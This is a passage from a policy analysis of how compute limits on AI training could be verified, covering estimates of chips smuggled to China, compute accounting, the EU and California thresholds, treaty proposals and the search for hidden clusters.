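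Epoch AI estimated the Chinese side by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. It assumed there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, mostly selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year each, and added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. This gives a median of 700,000. Combining the two sides gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all compute in China, but the share could range from a fifth to 57% on Epoch AI's figures for legal imports and domestic production.

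Even that range may be too narrow. Averaging two estimates reduces uncertainty only to the extent that their errors are independent, and Epoch AI thinks it likely that both estimates count some of the same chips. New evidence can also change the estimates sharply. When the Supermicro case became public, the newsletter ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. More recently, the research firm SemiAnalysis said that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents, that is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Epoch AI's range, though it may include chips that arrived during 2026.

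None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The best available estimate of those, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, is about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It adds up ranges for known projects, such as a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and applies a multiplier for undiscovered arrangements. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say. ChinaTalk also doubts that rented chips are very useful for large-scale training, citing communication delays. This is a weak reason to discount a large site, since chips in Johor need fast connections to one another, not to China.

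The estimate also predates the November rule, which may already be reducing the total. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out.

ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents of compute, including legal imports and domestic production, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese models need for training and use, gave nearly the same number. This agreement gives some support to the total, but it does not confirm the individual figures for smuggling and renting, because an error in one could offset an error in the other.

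Better location checks would help with part of this. If every US-designed chip had to respond to them, the number that didn't would be an upper limit on the number smuggled, and analysts could stop guessing at detection rates. The checks would not count the roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese chipmakers, or reveal who is renting a chip located in Johor.

BIS could verify all 10,000 chips under a licence and still be unsure whether its controls are working, because China's total compute is so uncertain. China might have 9% of the world's compute or 24%, taking ChinaTalk's figure of 20 million H100-equivalents as the world total. The difference is 3 million H100-equivalents, or 300 times the licensed shipment.

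## Permitted-use and reporting rules

Some rules concern what a company does with chips it openly has. A licence might let a data centre run finished models but not train new ones, or a law might make companies report how much computing went into each model. To check such a rule, a verifier needs a complete account of the known chips, because a company could hide a forbidden training run among permitted work. The verifier need not search for other buildings. Of the four checks, it needs 1A, 1B and 2A, but not 2B.

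### How to account for a cluster's work

Compute accounting compares what a cluster could have done with what its owner says it did:

1. Count the chips and the hours in the period.
2. Estimate the most work those chips could have done.
3. Subtract each declared workload, once the verifier has confirmed it.
4. Examine whatever is left.

Suppose inspectors count 10,000 H100s in a data centre and want to account for how they were used over 30 days. The chips had 7.2 million chip-hours available, enough for about 10^25 FLOP at 40% of peak speed. The owner declares that 5 million chip-hours were used for answering customers' requests and 1.3 million for adjusting existing models, and that chips were idle or under repair for another 540,000. That leaves 360,000 chip-hours, or 5%, unexplained.

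This is the equivalent of 500 chips running all month, or the whole cluster running for 36 hours. At 40% of peak speed, it would be enough for a training run of 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of 10^25. The same percentage matters much more in a larger cluster:

| H100s in the cluster | Work in a 5% remainder over 30 days | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
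| 10,000 | 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 19 months | 16 years |
| 100,000 | 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 58 days | 19 months |
| 1,000,000 | 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 days | 58 days |

A rule should therefore state its tolerance in operations, not as a percentage. It should also specify the period the tolerance covers, since an owner could save the model each month and continue training it within the next month's tolerance.

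The pattern of the missing hours helps explain them. Gaps of a few minutes on thousands of chips probably come from crashes and restarts. If the same 500 chips are missing for the whole month, inspectors can ask for the chips' power readings and talk to the staff who were on duty.

The second step is hard because the most work a chip could have done depends on how efficiently its software runs. Suppose the owner declares that a training job runs at 40% of peak speed, but the company's engineers have secretly raised that to 42%. The job finishes in about 95% of the declared time, leaving almost 5% of the chip-hours for other work without creating a gap in the log. An error of two percentage points in the efficiency estimate can hide as much work as the entire remainder in the example. Baker and colleagues list estimating a workload's best achievable efficiency as an open research problem.

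Their proposed remedy is to re-run parts of the declared work on physically secured chips and to compare the total with readings from power meters and other sensors. Much of this equipment still needs development and testing, but one recent result is encouraging. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares the electric current a chip draws with a reference recording of the declared work. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training. However, a corrupted reference recording could make it fail without warning, so the verifier has to control how the recordings are made.

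### Disclosing how a company divides its compute

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed applying this kind of accounting to whole companies. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) suggests that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. The group wants companies to slow the development of more capable AI, and a company that claims to be doing so needs a way to prove it.

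*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a procedure for measuring how much of a company's compute goes to improving AI capabilities. The company logs the chip-hours of every workload and details such as who started it, which chips it used and when. For research jobs, the log also identifies the code and data. For work done for customers, it records whether the results feed into training. The company converts the hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents, then uses AI and human reviewers to separate work that improves AI capabilities from everything else. It also estimates idle compute. In the paper's example, 66% of compute goes to improving capabilities, including 2% that serves customers but also feeds into training, and 7% is idle.

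The company might publish these figures every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, sampled at random in proportion to their compute. If 5% of the compute reported outside that category had really gone into capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one of the projects responsible about 79% of the time. At 2%, the chance falls to 45%. Someone would still have to recognise the project as capabilities work, which Dean and Larsen admit is hard to define crisply.

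They argue that auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even when companies have a strong incentive to cheat. This assumes auditing measures beyond the basic procedure, which they consider too weak to verify a slowdown. The 6% is an estimate for a system that nobody has built yet. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they are not very confident in any given detail.

A 6% error would be tolerable for some purposes but not for others. The blog version suggests capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute. If the error is a share of total compute, a company that reports 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. For a company with a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could do 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks. The disclosure would still be accurate enough to easily distinguish a company that reports 15% from one that spends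 66% of its compute on capabilities research.

Checking a percentage also requires knowing the total. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips truthfully reports that it uses 15,000 of them for capabilities research, but secretly rents 10,000 more and uses them all for the same purpose. The true share is 23%, rather than 15%. Lifland therefore gives auditors two tasks: to check that the company allocates its known compute as claimed, and to check that it has no hidden compute. The second task requires putting an upper bound on one company's compute. Auditors with full access to the company can try to do this using purchase records and rental contracts, without searching the country for data centres.

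### Fixed sets and cloud records

Auditors would have less to check if some chips were kept in fixed sets, which are small groups of chips with only a slow link to anything outside the group. Auditors could then largely rule out a big training run on those chips without knowing exactly what they were computing.

A set of 128 H100s with an outside link of 10 megabits a second could produce 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second for customers, since at about four bytes each the text needs only 3.2 megabits a second. Training a model across many sets requires sending far more data, because the sets must keep exchanging updates to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, a full update is two terabytes and would take more than 18 days to send over that link. A set could still train a model by itself, but at 40% of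 peak speed it would need over six years to do 10^25 FLOP.

Better algorithms could weaken this protection. If developers compressed the updates a hundredfold, the 18 days would shrink to under five hours. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, is also a difficulty because much of the computing goes into generating practice answers, which are text and fit through a slow link. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests recomputing the outputs to check that they are what the operator claims. That could cut the capacity for smuggling data out to below 0.01%, or about ten tokens a second in this example. The author guesses that developers would need at least a year to work around such constraints, unless AI was rapidly speeding up the research, which is a large exception.

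Cloud providers could sort workloads without changing how their chips are connected. A provider knows how many chips each customer rents and for how long, and it can measure the data traffic between those chips. A job that keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks looks different from one that answers scattered requests. A customer might split a large run into smaller jobs to avoid regulation, as some bank customers split cash deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that providers could probably detect this. Inspectors can also start with the jobs that use the most compute, as AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* recommends, and leave thousands of small ones alone.

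Each provider sees only its own part of a customer's work. If a company divides a run between several providers, only a regulator that combines their records can find the total.

### The EU and California thresholds

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 (2025) use training-compute thresholds to identify models that need extra scrutiny. Neither law limits model size. A company that crosses a threshold takes on duties, and it breaks the law only if it fails to meet them.

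| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Main duties | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | Publish a report when releasing a model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
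| Extra duties for large companies | None | Above $500 million in annual revenue: publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
| What investigators can demand | Documents, further information and access to the model, including its source code | SB 53 itself grants no power to inspect or audit |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large companies only |

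The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once it crosses 10^25 FLOP. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the provider's notification must include the estimated compute and how it was calculated. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

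Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP on a hidden cluster. It breaks the EU rule if it places the model on the EU market without notifying the Commission. The Commission counts some internal uses as placing on the market, such as running the model in a process essential to a product for others. But most breaches would involve a product that people in Europe are using, so an investigator can start with the model and ask how the company made it.

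The provider's technical documentation must cover the model's architecture, training data, computing resources and energy use, which allows a rough check of the reported training compute. By a standard rule of thumb, basic training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token of training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would therefore need about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the provider reported 8 × 10^24, the Commission would have good reason to ask for its logs. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning and the generation of artificial training data, so it is more useful for spotting implausibly low figures than for confirming correct ones.

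California's law, SB 53, extends further into a company's internal work. It applies to anyone who has trained a model above the threshold or begun to, and it requires large companies to assess the risks of models they use only internally. A company could therefore break the law with a model that never leaves a hidden cluster, leaving investigators no product to examine. California would need an upper bound on cluster size to certify that no company was doing this. But the Attorney General's job is to bring cases where there is evidence of a violation, just as tax authorities prosecute evasion without proving that everyone else has paid.

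Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* also reports the criticism that a threshold gives companies a reason to stop just short of it. If a company declares 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP for a model and that figure could be 5% too low, the regulator cannot tell whether the model is covered. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions each year and consider whether outsiders can verify who falls under them.

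### Why records go further at home

People disagree about how well California can check what companies report under SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a system in which companies disclose their practices and government bodies verify the claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of the law supports ARI. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

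Even so, a domestic regulator has evidence that a foreign inspector could not count on. A cluster of 10,000 chips leaves invoices, loan agreements, electricity bills and accounting entries. The company can falsify its own copies, but its suppliers, bank and power company hold others, and a court can order them to produce them. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that the state's Attorney General can subpoena documents and testimony under general state law, and planned in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". A government that wants to deceive a rival controls the courts, and may be able to make the supplier, the bank and the power company all give the same false account.

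Cloud providers hold some of the most useful records, but SB 53 places no duties on them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts SB 53 with SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would also have covered compute providers and auditors but never became law.

Staff are another source of information. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who report dangers or violations and requires large companies to give them an anonymous internal channel, but it covers only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A purchasing clerk or an electrician, who might be the first to notice an undeclared cluster, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. In a rival state, the same disclosure could count as treason. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say how well these work depends on how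 many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are.

Penalties make both kinds of evidence more useful, since companies are less likely to lie when lying is expensive. California's penalties are weak by this measure. A fine of $1 million is less than 1% of the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run, which takes about 69 million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed and would cost nearly $140 million at $2 an hour. Under the EU's rule, a company with €50 billion in turnover could face a fine of €1.5 billion. The Commission has less power over a foreign provider's records and staff, but it can threaten to restrict the provider's access to the European market.

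Domestic rules could also require much closer access. In late November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that frontier AI companies give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) supports the proposal. Evaluators who sit in the company's offices and read its internal messages would have a fair chance of hearing about a second cluster. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's inspectors do the same.

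### When a size limit requires an upper bound

A permitted-use rule can need an upper bound on cluster size because of a single clause limiting the size of training runs. Suppose a licence lets the data centre with 10,000 H100s train models, provided that no model uses more than 10^26 FLOP in training. The inspectors account for every chip-hour in a 30-day period and find one training job, of 10^25 FLOP. That job could be a tenth of a much larger run, with the rest done on chips the inspectors have never seen.

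The inspectors could try to rule out large clusters elsewhere, as an international limit on training runs would require. Or they could try to show that the job was self-contained by following the model from beginning to end. Its parameters should start as random numbers or match an existing model whose compute is on record. During training, the building's outside connections should be too slow to exchange updates with another site. When the job ends, the inspectors must know where the model goes, because someone could continue training it there. Network monitoring alone cannot show this, since a two-terabyte model fits on a disk that an employee can carry out.

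The chips could also contribute to a larger run without training anything, by generating practice answers or artificial data for a model in another building. The company could describe that work as serving customers, so Dean and Larsen want logs to record whether the output of each customer workload feeds into training. The inspectors can check that entry against the company's own training records, but not against those of an undeclared site.

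For the same reason, the EU and California have to track models as they move between companies or sites. California's SB 53 counts the compute a developer uses to fine-tune an earlier model. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be 8 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed it, but would appear to fall below it if the company declared only 7 × 10^24.

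A licence that allowed the data centre only to run finished models would be easier to verify, because any large training job there would break it, whatever was happening elsewhere.

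## Compute caps and training-run limits

Compute caps and training-run limits both need an upper bound on cluster size, because a large enough hidden cluster can break either rule. To enforce a cap, a verifier must know how many chips an actor has, but not what the chips are used for. Enforcing a training-run limit doesn't require knowing the total number of chips, but the verifier must account for what every known cluster is doing and rule out any hidden cluster big enough for a forbidden run.

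### How much room each rule leaves

Under a cap, the amount of hidden compute that would break the rule depends on how much the actor declares. Suppose a state has a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents. If it declares 60,000, the verifier has to rule out a hidden stock of more than 40,000, which would fill a very large data centre. If it declares 99,000, the verifier has to rule out a hidden stock of more than 1,000, and a building that holds 1,000 can look ordinary. A state that wants others to trust it can therefore help the verifier by staying well below its cap.

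Under a limit on training-run size, a verifier can tolerate only a fixed amount of unexplained work, counted across known and hidden chips together. At 40% of peak speed, one H100 does about 6.2 × 10^21 FLOP in 180 days, so about 1,600 H100s could reach a limit of 10^25 FLOP in that time. A state with a million declared H100s could exceed the limit without hiding any chips. If compute accounting left 1% of their time unexplained, the gap would equal the work of 10,000 H100s, about six times the limit. The unexplained hours might be scattered in fragments too short for training, but the verifier would have to establish that. For a state with a lot of compute, accounting for known clusters may be harder than ruling out hidden ones.

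A cap could replace the run limit and spare the verifier this accounting. But to guarantee that nobody in a state can do 10^25 FLOP in 180 days, it could allow only about 1,600 H100s there, which would end most of the state's AI services.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but prefers to let states keep their chips. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would allow existing AI services to continue in monitored data centres. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not determine.

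Monitoring chips instead of dismantling them leaves the world exposed to a state that openly abandons the treaty. A million H100s could do 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours and 10^27 in a month. Scher and colleagues estimate that a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild if states had dismantled their chips and the factories that make them. They still prefer monitoring because it preserves the benefits of current AI, but their draft lets the treaty's governing council limit annual chip production to keep the danger from growing.

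### The limits in four proposals

Of the four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, Scher and colleagues' sets the strictest limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, describes a "pause button" that would stop training runs above a threshold. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) both combine limits on total training compute with limits on processing speed.

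| Proposal | Prohibited | Allowed with a licence or monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 FLOP; further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP | Monitoring: training above 10^22 FLOP and clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Training above a threshold that regulators would set and revise | Closer scrutiny above a ceiling, for example 10^25 FLOP |
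| Miotti and colleagues | Training above 10^27 FLOP; speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | Licence: training above 10^25 FLOP; speeds above 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | Training above 10^27 FLOP; speeds above 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | Licence: training above 10^25 FLOP; speeds above 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

Koopmanschap and Barten list Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal as a prohibition at 10^25 FLOP. But Al Ramiah and colleagues give that figure only as an example of an "initial ceiling" that would trigger higher scrutiny, so a drafter should not treat it as a carefully chosen limit.

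The prohibitions in the other three proposals range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand. MIRI's limit of 10^24 is below the training compute of many existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in training, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training a dangerous model would need, and because algorithms will probably improve before any treaty takes effect.

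A low limit is harder to verify. In a separate explanation of its thresholds, MIRI acknowledges that a 10^26 FLOP run on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a 10^24 FLOP run on 1,000, but says it gave this difference little weight. More developers could also exceed a low limit. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26.

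The lowest threshold determines how small a hidden cluster the verifier must look for, even if that threshold only requires a licence, because an unlicensed run above it is also a violation. Aguirre, like Miotti and colleagues, would prohibit runs above 10^27 FLOP, which would take about 160,000 H100s in 180 days. To confirm that nobody trains above 10^25 FLOP without a licence, the verifier would have to rule out hidden clusters of about 1,600 H100s.

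MIRI's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP is lower still, and two H100s could reach it in 180 days. Scher and colleagues judge that training at this scale is probably harmless, and they acknowledge that people could do it on undeclared chips. The threshold is useful for supervising declared runs, but inspectors could not confirm that everyone obeys it.

### From a run limit to hidden chips

To find the smallest hidden cluster that could break a run limit, divide the limit by the work that one chip can do in the time available:

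number of chips = limit in FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × share of peak speed achieved × seconds)

The table assumes that each H100 has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and achieves 40% of it. The power figures assume 10 megawatts per 10,000 chips, and the prices use Scher and colleagues' figure of about $500,000 for 16 H100s in 2025.

| Run limit | H100s needed in 180 days | In one year | In two years | Power for the 180-day cluster | Price of its chips |
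|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 160 | 80 | 40 | 0.16 MW | $5 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,600 | 800 | 400 | 1.6 MW | $50 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 16,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 16 MW | $500 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 160,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 160 MW | $5 billion |

A company or a rich individual could afford the cluster in the first row. The one in the last row would cost billions of dollars and use as much electricity as a small city, though it would hold less than 1% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

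A limit on a training run's total compute doesn't restrict how long the run takes, so a cheater willing to wait needs fewer chips. Over ten years, eight H100s could do 10^24 FLOP. Nobody would ordinarily train a model that slowly, because better methods would overtake it. At the historical rate of progress, by the time a two-year run ends, newer methods could produce its model with about a ninth of the compute. But if a treaty also stops research on better methods, as MIRI proposes, the disadvantage of a slow run is much smaller. The drafter should therefore state the longest run the verifier must guard against, and assume a longer one if the treaty freezes research.

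The result also depends on how efficiently the cheater uses the chips. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Assuming 8-bit numbers and 50% of peak speed, Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in two years, compared with 40 in the table. On the same assumptions, about 65 chips could do it in 180 days. A verifier should use assumptions like these, which favour the cheater, because an estimate based on average efficiency will miss a cluster run by good engineers.

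These figures show a weakness in MIRI's draft treaty. Owners need not register clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, and Scher and colleagues consider this acceptable partly because two years is an impractically long time to train a new model. However, their limit for further training of existing models is ten times lower, at 10^23 FLOP, because a cheat could start from one of the many powerful models that developers have already released for download. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could exceed that limit after about 73 days.

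### How better algorithms push the limit down

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. The hidden cluster needed to train it in 180 days would shrink from 16,000 H100s to 5,400 after one year, 1,800 after two and 600 after three.

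Compliance with a fixed limit of 10^26 FLOP gets no harder to verify, but the limit restricts less each year because developers can train more capable models within it. Regulators could lower the limit to keep those models out of reach, but the verifier would then have to search for ever smaller clusters. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this search for hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail as the threshold falls.

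Progress may also be faster or less regular than this average. MIRI says more recent data point to a much faster trend. Scher and colleagues note that a single innovation, the transformer (the design behind modern language models), cut the compute required by a factor of about seven. A similar advance during a treaty could, with little warning, make a limit too high even if it was set with a comfortable margin.

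Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts regularly revise the threshold, using broad tests of ability. When a new model matched the performance of an earlier one with less compute, the panel would lower the threshold. This assumes that the panel hears about the new model, which a developer working in secret would have no reason to reveal.

MIRI would instead prohibit research that makes training much more efficient. Verifiers would interview researchers, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but they concede that a small project might involve only a few researchers and common hardware. The research ban therefore also depends on verifying that nobody is doing forbidden research, which cannot be done by counting chips.

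### Limits on clusters and limits on runs

Limiting the size of single clusters does not by itself limit the size of training runs, because a developer can spread a run over many small sites with some loss of efficiency. For example, if each cluster were limited to 10^19 FLOP/s, sixteen compliant clusters would together have enough compute for a run of 10^27 FLOP in 180 days.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, had a gap of this kind. The law firm Fenwick pointed out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that one provision covered a 10^26 FLOP run only if it took place in a single data centre with a capacity of at least 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s. The provision did not cover a site half that size, which could do the same run in 58 days, or several sites sharing the run.

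MIRI's draft already treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are. The difficulty is detection, because the owner of one small site can deny that it is part of anything larger. In MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the institute proposes or points to four countermeasures:

- **A memory limit.** Owners must also register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the total on 16 H100s. MIRI calculates that this nearly doubles the cost of a secret operation and forces the cheat to use many more sites.
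- **Early consolidation.** When the treaty takes effect, states locate existing chips and move them into monitored facilities, which leaves few for anyone to hide.
- **Whistleblower protection.** An operation with many sites needs many technicians, and any of them could report it in return for protection.
- **Challenge inspections.** The United States and China can have inspectors visit a suspicious site and look for evidence of links to others.

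MIRI concludes that such an operation would be unlikely to stay secret. This seems optimistic, especially about inspections. Under the draft treaty, a challenge inspection requires the consent of every member of the governing council, which initially consists of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The draft also limits these inspections to 20 a year in each state unless the council agrees to change the number.

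Consolidation is the most important of the four measures for an upper bound. A memory limit or a whistleblower raises the chance of catching a cheat, but a reliable count of chips limits how many anyone can be hiding, whether in one building or many. So if developers can spread a training run over many sites, verifying a run limit requires much the same count of total chips as verifying a compute cap, as well as an account of what the known chips are doing.

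To make this count, Scher and colleagues would give each state 120 days to find all its clusters above the registration size, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of their chips. The state would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any transfer. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so a state could not explain a missing chip just by saying it had been thrown away.

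The count has to include existing chips, though some people argue that this is unnecessary because new chips will soon make up most of the world's compute. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If 200,000 old H100s escaped monitoring and the world's stock grew to 100 million, they would be only 0.2% of it, but they could still do 10^27 FLOP in about five months. Voluntary registration would not be enough, since China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

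### What a national ban would need

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), the bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence in the United States and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

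The bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's office, includes systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks and systems that could disempower humanity. Nobody can convert that definition into a number of hidden chips. It is also hard to apply in advance because, as MIRI notes, developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. To look for violations before they happen, the new department would need to use a compute threshold instead. It would have to rule out hidden clusters of about 16,000 H100s if the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, or about 160 if it were 10^24 FLOP.

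To punish offenders under the bill, as under California's SB 53, the government needs only evidence against the people it charges. But the bill's supporters fear that a single superintelligence could escape human control, and a prosecution afterwards would come too late. The government would therefore need an upper bound on hidden clusters in the United States to be confident that the ban was working there.

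The US government would have good tools for enforcing a ban on large training runs at home. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could require owners to report every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, check chip distributors' sales records and interview people who build data centres. Police could investigate suspected concealment. If the ban also covered American companies that train models on chips rented abroad, domestic records would not be enough to enforce it.

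The ban's larger weakness is that it would not bind foreign developers. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which could in principle do 10^26 FLOP in about a day. Chinese companies could use them openly, so the United States would gain little by finding out whether China also had a hidden cluster. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might provide around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries that nobody enforced elsewhere might provide a couple of years.

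Sanders has also proposed limiting data centres instead of models. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Inspectors can check known building sites, but they would need to rule out secret ones to show that nobody was breaking the moratorium. Even full compliance would not limit the size of training runs, because developers could still use existing data centres. A ban on construction alone would not stop owners from installing faster chips in them.

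The superintelligence bill's sponsors recognise that a national ban is not enough, so the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, according to Sanders's office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Under such agreements, other countries would want their own assurance that the United States had no hidden clusters. An American regulator's finding that there were none would probably not satisfy China, even if it satisfied Congress.

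## How small a hidden cluster inspectors can rule out

The smallest hidden cluster that inspectors can rule out is much larger than the smallest one that could break a strict rule. Working from public evidence, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody had tried to hide them, but could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. A training run of 10^25 FLOP needs only about 1,600 H100s for 180 days.

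Inspectors can look for hidden clusters by counting the chips missing from the world's stock, searching for the physical signs of a data centre, and finding people who know about one.

### Chips made, located and retired

Production accounting treats the world's AI chips like goods in a warehouse:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips located − chips retired

If all three figures on the right were exact, the result would be an upper bound on the number of hidden chips. The best public figures come from Epoch AI, which compiled them to study the AI industry, not to police a treaty. They show where errors arise, though a verifier with access to company records could reduce those errors.

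Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the number of chips made from companies' revenue, chip prices and occasional disclosures. Most of its 90% ranges span about a factor of two. It covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which account for most of the world's AI computing capacity, but leaves out smaller makers. A verifier could get a nearly exact count from the manufacturers' records, because every chip has a serial number. It could check those records against the supply of parts, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) already estimates for the leading chip designers. If a company reported 100,000 finished chips but had bought enough memory for 110,000, it would need to explain the difference.

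The number of chips located is much less certain. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner, but according to Koopmanschap and Barten, it has identified the buildings that house only about three million, or 15% of the total. Epoch AI was looking for large sites that appear in public sources, so a fuller search would find more.

The ownership figures are estimates. To divide up Nvidia's sales, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. It then splits that half between them using analysts' estimates and each customer's capital spending. These sources can disagree widely, by 116,000 chips in Meta's case. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta acquired 224,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) in 2024, but Meta had said in January of that year that it planned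 to buy 340,000.

The delay between sale and installation adds another error. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that a chip company may record a sale when it delivers to a server assembler, and the chip may not start work in a data centre until months later. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If each took a month to install, about 270,000 would be in transit at any time, and the verifier would need shipping records to tell them apart from missing chips.

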